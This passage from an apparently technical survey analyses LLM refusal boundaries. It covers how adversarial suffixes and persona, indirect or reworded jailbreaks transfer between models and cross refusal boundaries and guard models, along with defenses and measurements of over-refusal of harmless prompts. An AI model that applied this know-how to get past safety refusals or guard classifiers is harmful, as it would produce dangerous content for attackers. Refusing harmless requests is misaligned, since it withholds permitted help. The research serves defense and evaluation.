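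Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less. Ball and colleagues compared the request each suffix was made for with the request it was tried on, using both the model's own activations and a separate sentence-similarity model. Suffixes transferred somewhat better between similar requests, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity, as measured by the separate model, multiplied the odds of success by at most 1.25.

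Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, saw a similar pattern in Mistral 7B, where suffixes moved unchanged to unrelated requests succeeded 51.3% of the time, with little variation between subject categories. If a suffix works on a request about fraud, developers therefore have little reason to expect it to work only on fraud.

### How well the results fit a flat boundary

If the boundary were flat and perpendicular to the refusal direction, success would depend only on the activation's final position along that direction, s − Δ. A larger push should then make an attack more likely to succeed, and higher refusal connectivity should make it less likely. The coefficients have the predicted signs in all four models, although the one for connectivity in Llama 3.2 is too small to be strong evidence.

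The picture also predicts that orthogonal shift should not matter, but this prediction fits the results less well. When Ball and colleagues tested orthogonal shift alone, larger shifts were associated with more success in every model. Once they accounted for the other measurements, the association became negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move an activation a long way probably tend to move it in several directions at once, so orthogonal shift tested alone partly reflects push.

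The mixed signs may also come from measuring orthogonal shift as a length, which ignores its direction. With the tilted boundary used earlier, the model refuses if the first coordinate exceeds 4.5. The suffix that moves (5, 5) to (2.2, 4.6) makes the model comply, but one that moved it to (5.4, 2.2) would not, even though both have a push of 2 and an orthogonal shift of 2. A regression that uses only the lengths can't distinguish these cases, so its coefficient for orthogonal shift would depend on which sideways movements are common in the sample.

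The measured quantities explain the least variation in Llama 3.2, about 19%, compared with 50% to 69% in the other three models. The coefficient for orthogonal shift in Llama 3.2 is also half as large as the coefficient for push. Something other than movement along the refusal direction seems to matter a good deal in this model.

The researchers measured push by running the model on the same request and suffix whose outcome they wanted to explain, so the coefficients describe what happens inside the model during a successful attack and don't predict success from the text alone. The 990,000 pairs also include requests that a model answers even without a suffix. Vicuna answers some of these, which may partly explain why refusal connectivity has such a large coefficient for that model.

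### From one model to another

Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression on 9,900 pairs gave broadly the same pattern as within Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34 for push. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find any significant effect.

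One explanation is that Llama 3.2 is harder to attack, so a suffix that works on it has to be strong. For example, a request might have to move 6 units to cross the boundary in Llama 3.2 but only 3 in Qwen, and a suffix might move it half as far in the other model as in the one it was found on. A suffix that moves the request 6 units in Llama 3.2 would then move it 3 units in Qwen, which is just enough. But a suffix found on Qwen that moves it 4 units there would move it only 2 in Llama 3.2, far short of the boundary. Qwen also complied more often under its own suffixes, however, so it may be easier to attack with suffixes from any model. Results from a single pair of models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

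It is not obvious why any of the push should carry over from one model to another. Two models can have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the same coordinate may have a different role in each. Suppose two models behave identically, both refusing when a harm score x is high. One stores the score as (x, 0) and reads the first coordinate, while the other stores it as (0, x) and reads the second. Subtracting 5 from the first coordinate lowers the score only in the first model, but a change to the text that lowers x by 5 lowers the score in both.

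*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple pair of networks and tests it on real ones. Attacks that directly altered a language model's activations worked on that model but did not transfer to others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that attacks on activations transfer only when the models' internal geometries align, while attacks on inputs that the models share transfer readily. On this account, text attacks may transfer well because different models take in much the same text.

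Using the same text does not guarantee transfer, however, since two models can respond to it differently. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran 33 attacks on 20 open models to test whether attacks transfer more between models that represent prompts in similar ways. Because the models use different coordinates, they checked whether prompts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

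Both this similarity, measured on harmless prompts, and the attack's strength on the first model predicted transfer. Attacks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that hide the request in a cipher. That makes sense if models represent ordinary language in similar ways but differ in how well they handle unusual codes.

Similar models might also share training data or methods, which could cause the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike by training one to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. In three pairs of models, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and attacks then transferred more often between the two. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, especially since the imitated replies contained no harmful material. But imitation changes more about a model than its similarity score. The rise in transfer also did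 not closely follow the rise in similarity, which the researchers suggest is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Wertheizer and colleagues measured the similarity between models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of prompts is arranged in each model's activations. If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, three prompts at −1, 0 and 1 in one model and at 2, 0 and −2 in another would have a CKA of 1, because the arrangements differ only in scale and reflection. If the values in the second model were 1, −2 and 1, the CKA would be 0.

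Within a model family, suffixes transferred much more between models with higher CKA similarity (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, and three other similarity measures showed the same reversal. Wertheizer and colleagues used harmful prompts and left out some outlying models, while Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts and a wider range of attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. On this evidence, similarity is a good guide to suffix transfer within a family, but a high score between unrelated models does not reliably predict it.

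### Whether one fix can reach as far as one attack

If many attacks work by moving activations in the same way, a developer might stop them all by blocking that movement. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested whether several types of attack, including role play, distracting text and suffixes, move activations similarly. For each type, they averaged the change in activation between the plain request and the attack version. In four models that are fairly easy to attack, the average changes for different types had mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

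The researchers then took the average change in activations produced by one type of attack and subtracted it while the model processed attacks of other types that had previously succeeded. The success rate fell substantially, and by much more than when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Even the vector computed from meaningless suffixes made attacks in ordinary language less successful. These results support a shared mechanism, although each test used only 20 successful attacks per type.

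The attack types are similar partly because they suppress the signal of harm. Subtracting an attack type's vector therefore partly amounts to adding the harm direction, which can make models refuse harmless requests. But the attack types also share something else, because when Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed the harm direction from the vectors, the vectors remained almost as similar to one another as before.

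Ben-Tov and colleagues built a narrower fix from their finding about attention. While the model runs, the fix finds the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and divides them by ten. It needs no training and does not have to recognize any particular suffix. On a set of 1,500 suffix attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. One change can therefore weaken many suffixes, as expected if the suffixes share a mechanism.

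Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, provide evidence against a single mechanism behind successful jailbreaks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. On attack types included in training, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time in all five models and more than 80% in three. On types left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing, except in one model from the Mistral family.

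The two results can be reconciled. A classifier can learn details that predict success only for certain types of attack, such as how closely a prompt follows a particular format, and those details are useless on a new type. Pushing activations toward refusal may still work, because different features could lead to the same loss of refusal. That would be another reason to repair the link between harm and refusal, as HARC does.

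Even so, a fix may not work as broadly as the attack it targets. The developer has to stop every adversarial string because an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker can also keep trying, so even the 9% success rate in Gemma after the fix leaves a good chance of getting through.

Unlike attackers, developers must also keep their models answering harmless requests. *AnchorRep* trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts are arranged differently from another model's, while other parts of the training preserve refusal and normal replies. In Mistral 7B, the success rate of suffixes made on other models fell from 36% to about 1%, and over-refusal rose by only 4 percentage points.

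When Wertheizer and colleagues left out the part of the training that makes the two models' geometry differ, transferred suffixes failed completely, but over-refusal rose by 32 points. At the right strength, the change in geometry limited over-refusal of harmless requests. The rest of the training was enough to stop the transfer, so the low transfer rate does not prove that shared geometry caused the original vulnerability.

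Fixing a shared mechanism also leaves models vulnerable to attacks that avoid it. After the same training, attacks made directly against the defended models did worse in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But an attack that reframes the meaning of a request still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 50%. Attacks that alter the model's input vectors, which require access to its weights, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

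An attacker can reuse the text of a suffix on other models, but a change to one model's weights protects only that model. The change can also make the model look safer than it is. *Snare* (2026) compared base models with versions that had a small trained defense added, and found that suffixes made on either version almost never worked on the other. Nearly all old suffixes would therefore fail if replayed against the defended model, even if it had new weaknesses. Angell and colleagues think that training safeguards into a model cannot fully solve the problem, because an attacker can make a stand-in model more like the target using only harmless replies. They recommend filters outside the model, which a developer can inspect and update independently.

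## When a paraphrase changes whether the model refuses

Ordinary rewording can change whether a model refuses, without the deliberate search used to find an adversarial suffix. A paraphrase flip occurs when a model refuses one wording of a request and answers another with the same meaning. Flips occur even near a flat boundary, so they can suggest but not establish that the boundary is ragged, with pockets of refusal and compliance scattered among similar prompts. Interpreting them requires knowing which requests flip, how often, and how similar the two wordings are.

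### Flips on harmless prompts

To study flips on harmless prompts, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduced ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from three public benchmarks and generated five variants of each by changing the vocabulary, the tone or the strength of alarming words. Each variant had to pass three automatic checks:

- To keep the meaning, its sentence embedding (a vector that a small separate model computes to represent meaning) needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's.
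- To rule out trivial edits, its overlap in characters with the original could be at most 0.90.
- Its risk score from three classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

The researchers then looked for refusals that seem inconsistent with the model's other decisions. For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They scored each answered prompt a against r with

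score(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the two prompts' tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled from 0 to 1. A pair with a drift of 0.8, a probability shift of 0.3 and a contrast of 0.8 scores (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.75.

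The confusion index of r is the average over the five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index. The table covers five of the nine models.

| Model | Prompts refused | Mean index | Depth | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 0.028 | 50.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 0.038 | 40.88% |
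| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.034 | 0.40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 0.033 | 6.10% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 0.030 | 29.70% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was about 100 times higher. The researchers conclude that two models can refuse equally often even when one has a much less stable refusal boundary.

Most of that contrast comes from the threshold. The mean index varies only from 0.67 to 0.75 across the nine models, and the cutoff of 0.75 is just above Mistral's mean but far above Qwen's. If the index values follow bell curves with the reported means and depths, the expected confusion rates are 37% for Mistral and 0.9% for Qwen, close to the observed rates. Lowering the cutoff to 0.70 would raise the expected rates to about 83% and 19%, and lowering it to 0.65 would raise them to about 99% and 72%.

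A high index is also hard to interpret. All three parts of the score increase as the model processes the two prompts more differently, but opposite decisions are most contradictory when the model processes the prompts similarly. The embeddings and probabilities come from the model under test, so an index of 0.70 may not mean the same thing for two different models. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Llama 2 13B answered only 4,054 prompts, compared with 10,225 for Mistral, so its nearest answered prompts are probably less similar to the refused ones.

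The similarity requirement of 0.60 is loose as well, because two sentences on the same topic can meet it while asking for different things. In Mistral 7B, the highest confusion rate (64.3%) was among prompts that kept much of the original wording but differed in meaning, a group with only about 14 refusals. The researchers also identified refusals by matching stock phrases, which is often inaccurate.

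The confusion rates do not show that Mistral's refusal boundary is 100 times less stable than Qwen's. A more direct measure of inconsistency would be the share of paraphrase clusters in which a model refuses some versions and answers others.

### Flips on harmful requests

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with harmful requests that two older OpenAI models had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1. Each request had 25 variants from five families, such as assigning the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin read each reply and labeled it a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

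GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one escape, meaning a variant that the model fully or partly answered.

These figures are compatible because every variant is another chance to fail. If each variant had an independent 6% chance of escaping, seven variants would produce at least one escape for 1 − 0.94⁷, or 35%, of requests. With 25 variants per request and the measured escape rates of 4.37% for GPT-4o and 5.28% for GPT-4.1, independence predicts at least one escape for 67% and 74% of requests, respectively. The observed shares are less than half as large, so the escapes cluster in particular requests. All 71 escapes in GPT-4o came from 18 of the 65 requests, about four each.

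A flat boundary would produce clustering. Suppose that, in the earlier model that refuses when a score is at least 5, rewording shifts the score at random with a standard deviation of 1. A request that scores 6 falls below the threshold in about 16% of rewordings, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for a request that scores 9. If 28% of requests score 6 and the rest score 9, the overall escape rate is about 4.4%, and nearly all the escapes come from the requests near the boundary. This closely matches the GPT-4o results.

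Pockets of compliance that surround only some requests would give similar counts, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts of the boundary. It is evidence against a boundary where every request has the same small chance of landing in a pocket.

The kind of output requested mattered more than the family of rewording, which had a statistically significant but small effect. Requests for extortion text escaped refusal in 16.0% of variants on GPT-4o and 24.0% on GPT-4.1. The rates were 6.7% and 9.3% for code that records keystrokes, and zero for other malware code. Keyword rules assigned the requests to these categories, so some may be in the wrong one.

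Some variants are not strict paraphrases. One family asks for a conceptual description instead of a procedure, a milder request that a model might reasonably answer. Heverin also did not resend the unchanged requests 25 times, so some escapes may be due to random sampling.

### Separating rewording from chance

The risk of mistaking chance for a paraphrase effect is easy to calculate. If a model refuses a prompt with probability R, two runs on exactly the same text give different decisions with probability

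2R(1 − R).

If a model refuses a prompt with probability R, the chance that exactly one of two independent responses to it is a refusal is 2R(1 − R). This is 9.5% for R = 0.95 and 50% for R = 0.5. A study that samples each wording once will therefore find flips even if rewording has no effect, and will find most of them near the boundary, where R is close to 0.5.

Always picking the most probable token reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when runs were repeated with that setting, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels changed. The study used different models and prompts from Heverin's, but escape rates of 4% to 5% are not far above that noise.

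Labeling choices also affect how inconsistent a model appears. In Larsen's experiment, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label on 92.5% of prompts, ranging from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. One sample is therefore usually enough to classify a prompt, but it is least reliable for the borderline prompts that are most likely to flip.

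Differences between prompts also determine what repeated sampling reveals. Let q be the chance that one reply to a given prompt is unsafe. In Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the expected share of prompts with at least one unsafe reply in k samples is

Π_k = 1 − E[(1 − q)^k],

where E is the average over prompts. If q is 0.5 for every prompt, nine samples leave only 0.2% of prompts without an unsafe reply. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is the same, but the share left is 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after nine samples and 1% after 99, because some prompts are almost perfectly safe. In tests of Llama and OLMo models without an attack, Halder and colleagues observed this kind of slow decline. More sampling mostly exposes the prompts that are already near the boundary, as rewording does.

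### Flips in newer models

Studies that sample each version several times give stronger evidence that wording matters. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested eight open models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on harmless prompts that each model refused. They replaced one word with a synonym and sampled ten replies. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word that had little influence on refusal, and the rate changed by at most 2 points, which is consistent with no effect.

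Chance cannot explain the difference between the two replacements. But Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations to choose the influential word, so a random synonym swap would probably have less effect.

Paraphrasing harmful requests can have much larger effects. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and people confirmed this on a sample. In eight tries at each version, Gemma 4 31B answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

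Some indirect requests may be milder, in which case answering them would not be a failure. Karne therefore compared the answers with what the original request asked for. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the bluntest form and answered in a softer one, 297 had at least one answer that two automatic graders both rated harmful. Counting a request as answered if any of eight tries succeeded gives larger shares than a single try would, but the difference between the levels is far too large to be noise.

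There is less evidence about paraphrases in the leading closed models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, resampled refused prompts in six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, drawing four new replies to each prompt without changing its text. Out of a pool of about 7,000 prompts, 9 to 144 per model received both refusals and non-refusals. Sampling noise therefore still affects whether these models refuse, on a small share of prompts.

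The same study shows that context can change whether a model answers an identical request. Jordan tested 60 requests for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when they came first in a conversation, but only 10.8% after it had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. Compliance fell in all nine models tested. Changing the substance of a request had an even stronger effect. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the topic, 263 were no longer refused. Because the rewritten requests asked for something different, this result is weak evidence about paraphrases, but it agrees with Heverin's finding that the kind of output requested matters a great deal.

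### Personas and roles

Adding a persona changes a request more than rewording it does, but less than replacing it. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts as a person from one of 15 social groups would. They used nine versions of the prompt, combining three phrasings with three sets of instructions about the form of the answer. All the requests were harmless, and the researchers detected refusals by their opening phrases.

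The choice of model had the largest effect on refusal, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing of the prompt. On average, models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness requests, while the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested refused none.

Personas affected refusals more in some models than in others. Refusal rates averaged about 15% for a Black persona, 12% for a White one, and 4% for a man or an able-bodied person. These prompts differ slightly in meaning, since asking how a Black person would judge a text invites the model to speak for a group. The gaps in refusal rates are still a concern because the task is harmless for every persona.

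Phrasing could still change the model's decision on many individual texts, despite its small effect on the overall refusal rate. If one phrasing turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, the overall rate stays the same. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured the effect of phrasing on the overall rate, not how often it changes the decision on a particular text.

Claims about how a user's role affects refusals also need to be tested with different wordings. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that refusals increased when a prompt said that the user worked in the legal system, and then tested paraphrases of that statement on 200 requests. Paraphrasing the lawyer statement changed the number of refusals by only one in a Llama model, but raised it from 34 to 57 in Apertus, another open model. Both wordings increased refusals, so the role itself had an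 effect, but the size of that effect in Apertus depended heavily on the wording.

### Training guard models to ignore wording

Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. A guard has its own boundary, which paraphrases can also cross. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) gave six open guards paraphrased versions of model replies. They counted a flip if at least one paraphrase moved the guard's safety score across 0.5, changing its label.

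When the original reply had a score of at least 0.75, rewording it flipped the guard's label in fewer than 1% of cases. For scores between 0.25 and 0.75, the rate ranged from 24% to 83%, as expected near the threshold. For scores of 0.25 or less, where the guard had confidently labeled the reply unsafe, rewording still flipped the label to safe in 36% to 75% of cases.

To make the scores more consistent, the researchers trained each guard on sets of paraphrases without human labels. For a set with scores p₁ to p_n, they chose a target p̂ and minimized

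(1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|.

The choice of target matters because a guard can be perfectly consistent by labeling everything safe. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, flips became rare, but scores rose and accuracy fell. They therefore used a more cautious target when a few high scores stood apart from the rest. For scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90, the mean is 0.41, but their rule would use the 25th percentile, about 0.24.

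With this method, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by 1 to 3 points in five of the six guards. The benefits carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips from confidently unsafe scores became rarer in all six guards, but flips from confidently safe scores became more common in three.

Some of the flips may also have been correct. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the original meaning. On a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the required level of similarity. One pair in the study was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but only the second lets authorized people in. Training a guard to score such sentences alike could make it ignore differences in meaning.

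Karne's training experiment used human-labeled sources and measured both missed harmful requests and false alarms on harmless ones. Before training, the guard model, Qwen3Guard, caught 24% of held-out indirect requests that Gemma had answered. After training on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness, it caught 98%. However, it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, up from less than 1%. It had apparently learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm.

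Adding harmless training prompts at the same three levels reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. Average recall on 24 benchmarks outside the training data rose from 44% to 55%. But the guard flagged 9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%, because the harmless training prompts contained few violent words.

Adding only more safe examples could make the guard worse at catching indirectly worded harmful requests. When Karne trained the guard on harmful requests in their original wording and on safe prompts from OR-Bench, it caught only 4% of the indirect requests. Many of the safe prompts were themselves indirect, so the guard seems to have learned that this style was safe. Training data need both safe and harmful examples in a given style to teach a guard to ignore that style.

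### Smoothness depends on the distance

Whether these flips make a boundary jagged depends on how one measures the distance between prompts. Given a distance d, the refusal rate varies smoothly if there is a moderate number L such that

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

for every pair of prompts x and y. Prompts that are close together must then have similar refusal rates. A model can meet this condition for one distance and fail it for another.

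The simplest way to measure the distance between two prompts is to count the words that differ. Both replacements in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues change one word, but one lowered refusal by up to 28 points and the other by no more than 2. This count is therefore a poor measure of how far an edit moves a prompt toward the boundary.

Distance in meaning works better for judging whether a model treats users consistently. If two wordings express exactly the same intent, their distance is zero, and the condition requires equal refusal rates. The refusal rates for Karne's blunt and indirect requests differ, so they violate the condition however large L is. In practice, researchers estimate distance in meaning with embeddings, language models or human judges, and each can treat different requests as equivalent. If an embedding ignores a small but important word, a justified change in the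 decision would look like a flip.

Prompts with the same meaning can produce activations that are far apart. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest form and answered in a softer one, the harm signal fell by an average of 3.8 times its standard deviation among benign prompts. Refusal changed abruptly relative to intent, but the activations also moved far, so the boundary could still be smooth in activation space.

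Activation distance depends on the layer and token position, and on whether researchers measure the whole shift or only its component along one direction. Karne took the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording and removed its component along the guard's harm direction. Adding the remainder still raised the share of flagged requests from 26% to 85%, so measuring distance only along that direction would have missed most of what changed the label.

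The distance also depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ranked about 70,000 words by how far each shifted Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal when added to a prompt. The ranking for harmless prompts that the model refused correlated at only 0.32 with the ranking for harmless prompts that it answered, so no fixed list of word distances could describe both cases.

Almost any boundary can look smooth if we choose a distance that tracks refusal itself. For example, if d measures only movement along a direction chosen for its effect on refusal, a large change in the refusal rate will usually come with a large d. Such a distance is useful for finding out whether one patch could stop many paraphrases, since they may all cross the boundary through the same movement. But a model that refuses a user's harmless question because of one word is still inconsistent, even if d is large.

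## Fractal boundaries in training settings and their bearing on refusal

How smooth a boundary looks can depend on scale as well as on the choice of distance. A boundary that looks ragged from afar may be smooth up close, or it may be a fractal, a shape that keeps revealing new detail as one zooms in. If the refusal boundary were a fractal, even knowing an activation near it very precisely would often not be enough to predict whether the model refuses.

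The suggestion that the refusal boundary might be fractal rests mostly on research into a different boundary, the one between training runs that succeed and those that fail.

### Mapping success and failure in training

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a very small network many times while changing only two settings. The network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and a single output, which makes 272 weights, and it tried to fit 272 random examples. Each run took 500 or 1,000 steps of gradient descent,

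W ← W − η g(W),

where W is the list of weights, g(W) is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The hidden layer had one learning rate and the output layer had another. The starting weights and the data stayed the same, so each pair of learning rates was a point in a plane with a single outcome.

A training run could converge, with the loss settling down, or diverge, with the loss growing out of control. In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025), the loss started at 1, and a run counted as converged if its last 20 losses averaged less than 1 and as diverged otherwise.

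Sohl-Dickstein colored the two outcomes differently in images of 4,096 by 4,096 points, so one image took nearly 17 million training runs. Each of about 50 images magnified the boundary twice as much as the one before. The boundary stayed intricate as the scale changed by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ in all six versions of the experiment, which included a network without nonlinear units, training on a single example, and training on small random batches. In a blog post on the same experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) explains that the last images turn blocky because 64-bit numbers have only about 16 digits, too few to distinguish neighboring points at that scale.

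The result does not cover the whole boundary. Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions by hand and notes that some stretches cannot be fractal. For example, when the hidden layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer learns, and the problem reduces to linear regression, which has a simple exact solution. The fine structure appeared only at the edge between success and failure, but that edge matters in practice because the learning rates that train a network fastest usually lie close to it.

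### Box-counting dimension

To measure how intricate a boundary is, cover the plane with a grid of square boxes of side ε and count the boxes that the boundary passes through. If the count N(ε) grows like ε^(−D) as the boxes shrink, D is the box-counting dimension:

D = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε), as ε goes to 0.

Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a smooth curve, so D = 1, and quadruples the number needed to cover a filled region, so D = 2. The Koch curve, a standard fractal that looks like the edge of a snowflake, needs four times as many boxes when their side shrinks to a third, so D = log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) cites an estimate of 1.25 for the coast of Britain.

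Sohl-Dickstein estimated the fractal dimension D for every image in a zoom sequence and took the median. According to Torkamandi, the estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across the experiments, and the boundary for the network trained on small batches had a dimension of 1.55. At that dimension, halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number needed to cover the boundary by about 2.9.

A high estimated dimension D does not by itself prove that a boundary is a fractal. If a coin toss decided the color of every point, nearly every box would contain both colors at any scale, and D would be close to 2. The estimate is informative only if the outcomes are repeatable and the images show structure instead of noise.

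### How much precision helps

The dimension determines how quickly better control over the settings makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose a researcher knows the two learning rates only to within an error ε. The outcome is uncertain for points within about ε of the boundary. Roughly N(ε) boxes cover those points, and each box has area ε², so the uncertain share of the plane scales as

N(ε) × ε² ∝ ε^(2−D).

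The exponent 2 − D is called the uncertainty exponent. Cutting the uncertain share tenfold requires shrinking ε by a factor of 10^(1/(2−D)).

| Dimension D | Uncertainty exponent | Finer control needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth) | 1 | 10 times |
| 1.17 | 0.83 | 16 times |
| 1.55 | 0.45 | about 170 times |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 10⁵⁰ times |

For example, suppose 20% of a region is uncertain at an error of 0.01. If the boundary were smooth, reducing the error to 0.001 would cut the uncertain share to 2%. With D = 1.55, reaching 2% would require an error of about 0.00006. With D = 1.98, it would require more precision than ordinary computer number formats have.

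The law gives only the rate of improvement. A very intricate boundary can occupy a small corner of the plane and leave the outcome obvious almost everywhere else. The law also holds only over the range of scales where the count grows at the same rate.

### Why repeated updates can make a fractal

The Mandelbrot set comes from repeating the rule z ← z² + c, starting from z = 0. With c = −1, z alternates between −1 and 0 forever, while with c = 1 it grows without limit (1, 2, 5, 26, ...). The set contains every complex number c for which z stays bounded, and its boundary is a fractal. Gradient descent also repeats a rule, and the learning rate plays the role of c.

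Repeating an update rule does not always produce a fractal boundary. On the loss x², gradient descent gives x ← (1 − 2η)x, which converges for any η between 0 and 1 and diverges above 1, so the boundary is the single point η = 1. Fractals typically need a rule that both stretches and folds.

Repeating a simple rule can produce a fractal. One such rule triples any number up to 1/2 and replaces any larger number x with 3(1 − x). It stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to three times its length and folds it in half. The middle third lands above 1 and then runs off toward minus infinity. On the next step, the middle third of each remaining piece leaves too. After k steps, 2^k pieces remain, each 3^(−k) long. The points that never leave form a fractal of dimension log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

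A slightly bumpy loss is enough to produce a similar effect. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a ripple to the simple loss:

f(x) = x² + a cos(2πx/λ).

With a = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the ripple's contribution to the gradient can swing from +12.6 to −12.6 when x changes by 0.05. A slightly different learning rate therefore leads to a slightly different x, then a very different gradient, and soon a different path.

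Liu divided the learning rates from 0 to 1.5 into as many as 2³² segments and counted the segments whose two ends had different outcomes. The count grew almost in proportion to the number of segments, giving a dimension of 0.996. Multiplying x² by a ripple, instead of adding a ripple to it, gave a dimension of 0.837. These dimensions are for points on a line, where a few isolated points have dimension 0 and the whole line has dimension 1, so they are not comparable with the 1.17 to 1.98 measured in a plane.

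The dimension rose above zero when a/λ² passed about 1/(2π²), or roughly 0.05. That is also where the loss stops being convex, meaning its slope no longer always increases from left to right. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so Liu's result makes fractal boundaries in their training much less surprising.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that a fractal boundary exists in one simple problem, where gradient descent looks for numbers whose product matches a target. They varied the starting weights but not the learning rate. When the loss penalized large weights, the boundary between convergence and divergence, once simplified by symmetry, consisted of three smaller copies of itself. This happens because the update stretches and folds a region so that it covers itself three times. The boundary's estimated dimension was 1.249, so a tenfold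 cut in uncertainty about whether training converges takes about 21 times finer control of the starting weights.

Without the penalty, the boundary was smooth except at a set of starting points with zero total area. But near the boundary, a tiny change in the starting weights could lead to a very different solution. Successful runs can therefore end in different places even when the boundary between success and failure is smooth.

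Step size also mattered in a real network. When Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer network on photographs, the size of the final weights varied smoothly with the learning rate at low rates and erratically at high ones.

### Transformers and Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Torkamandi used it to train a small transformer with two layers and 95,973 weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The attention layers had one learning rate, and the rest of the model had another.

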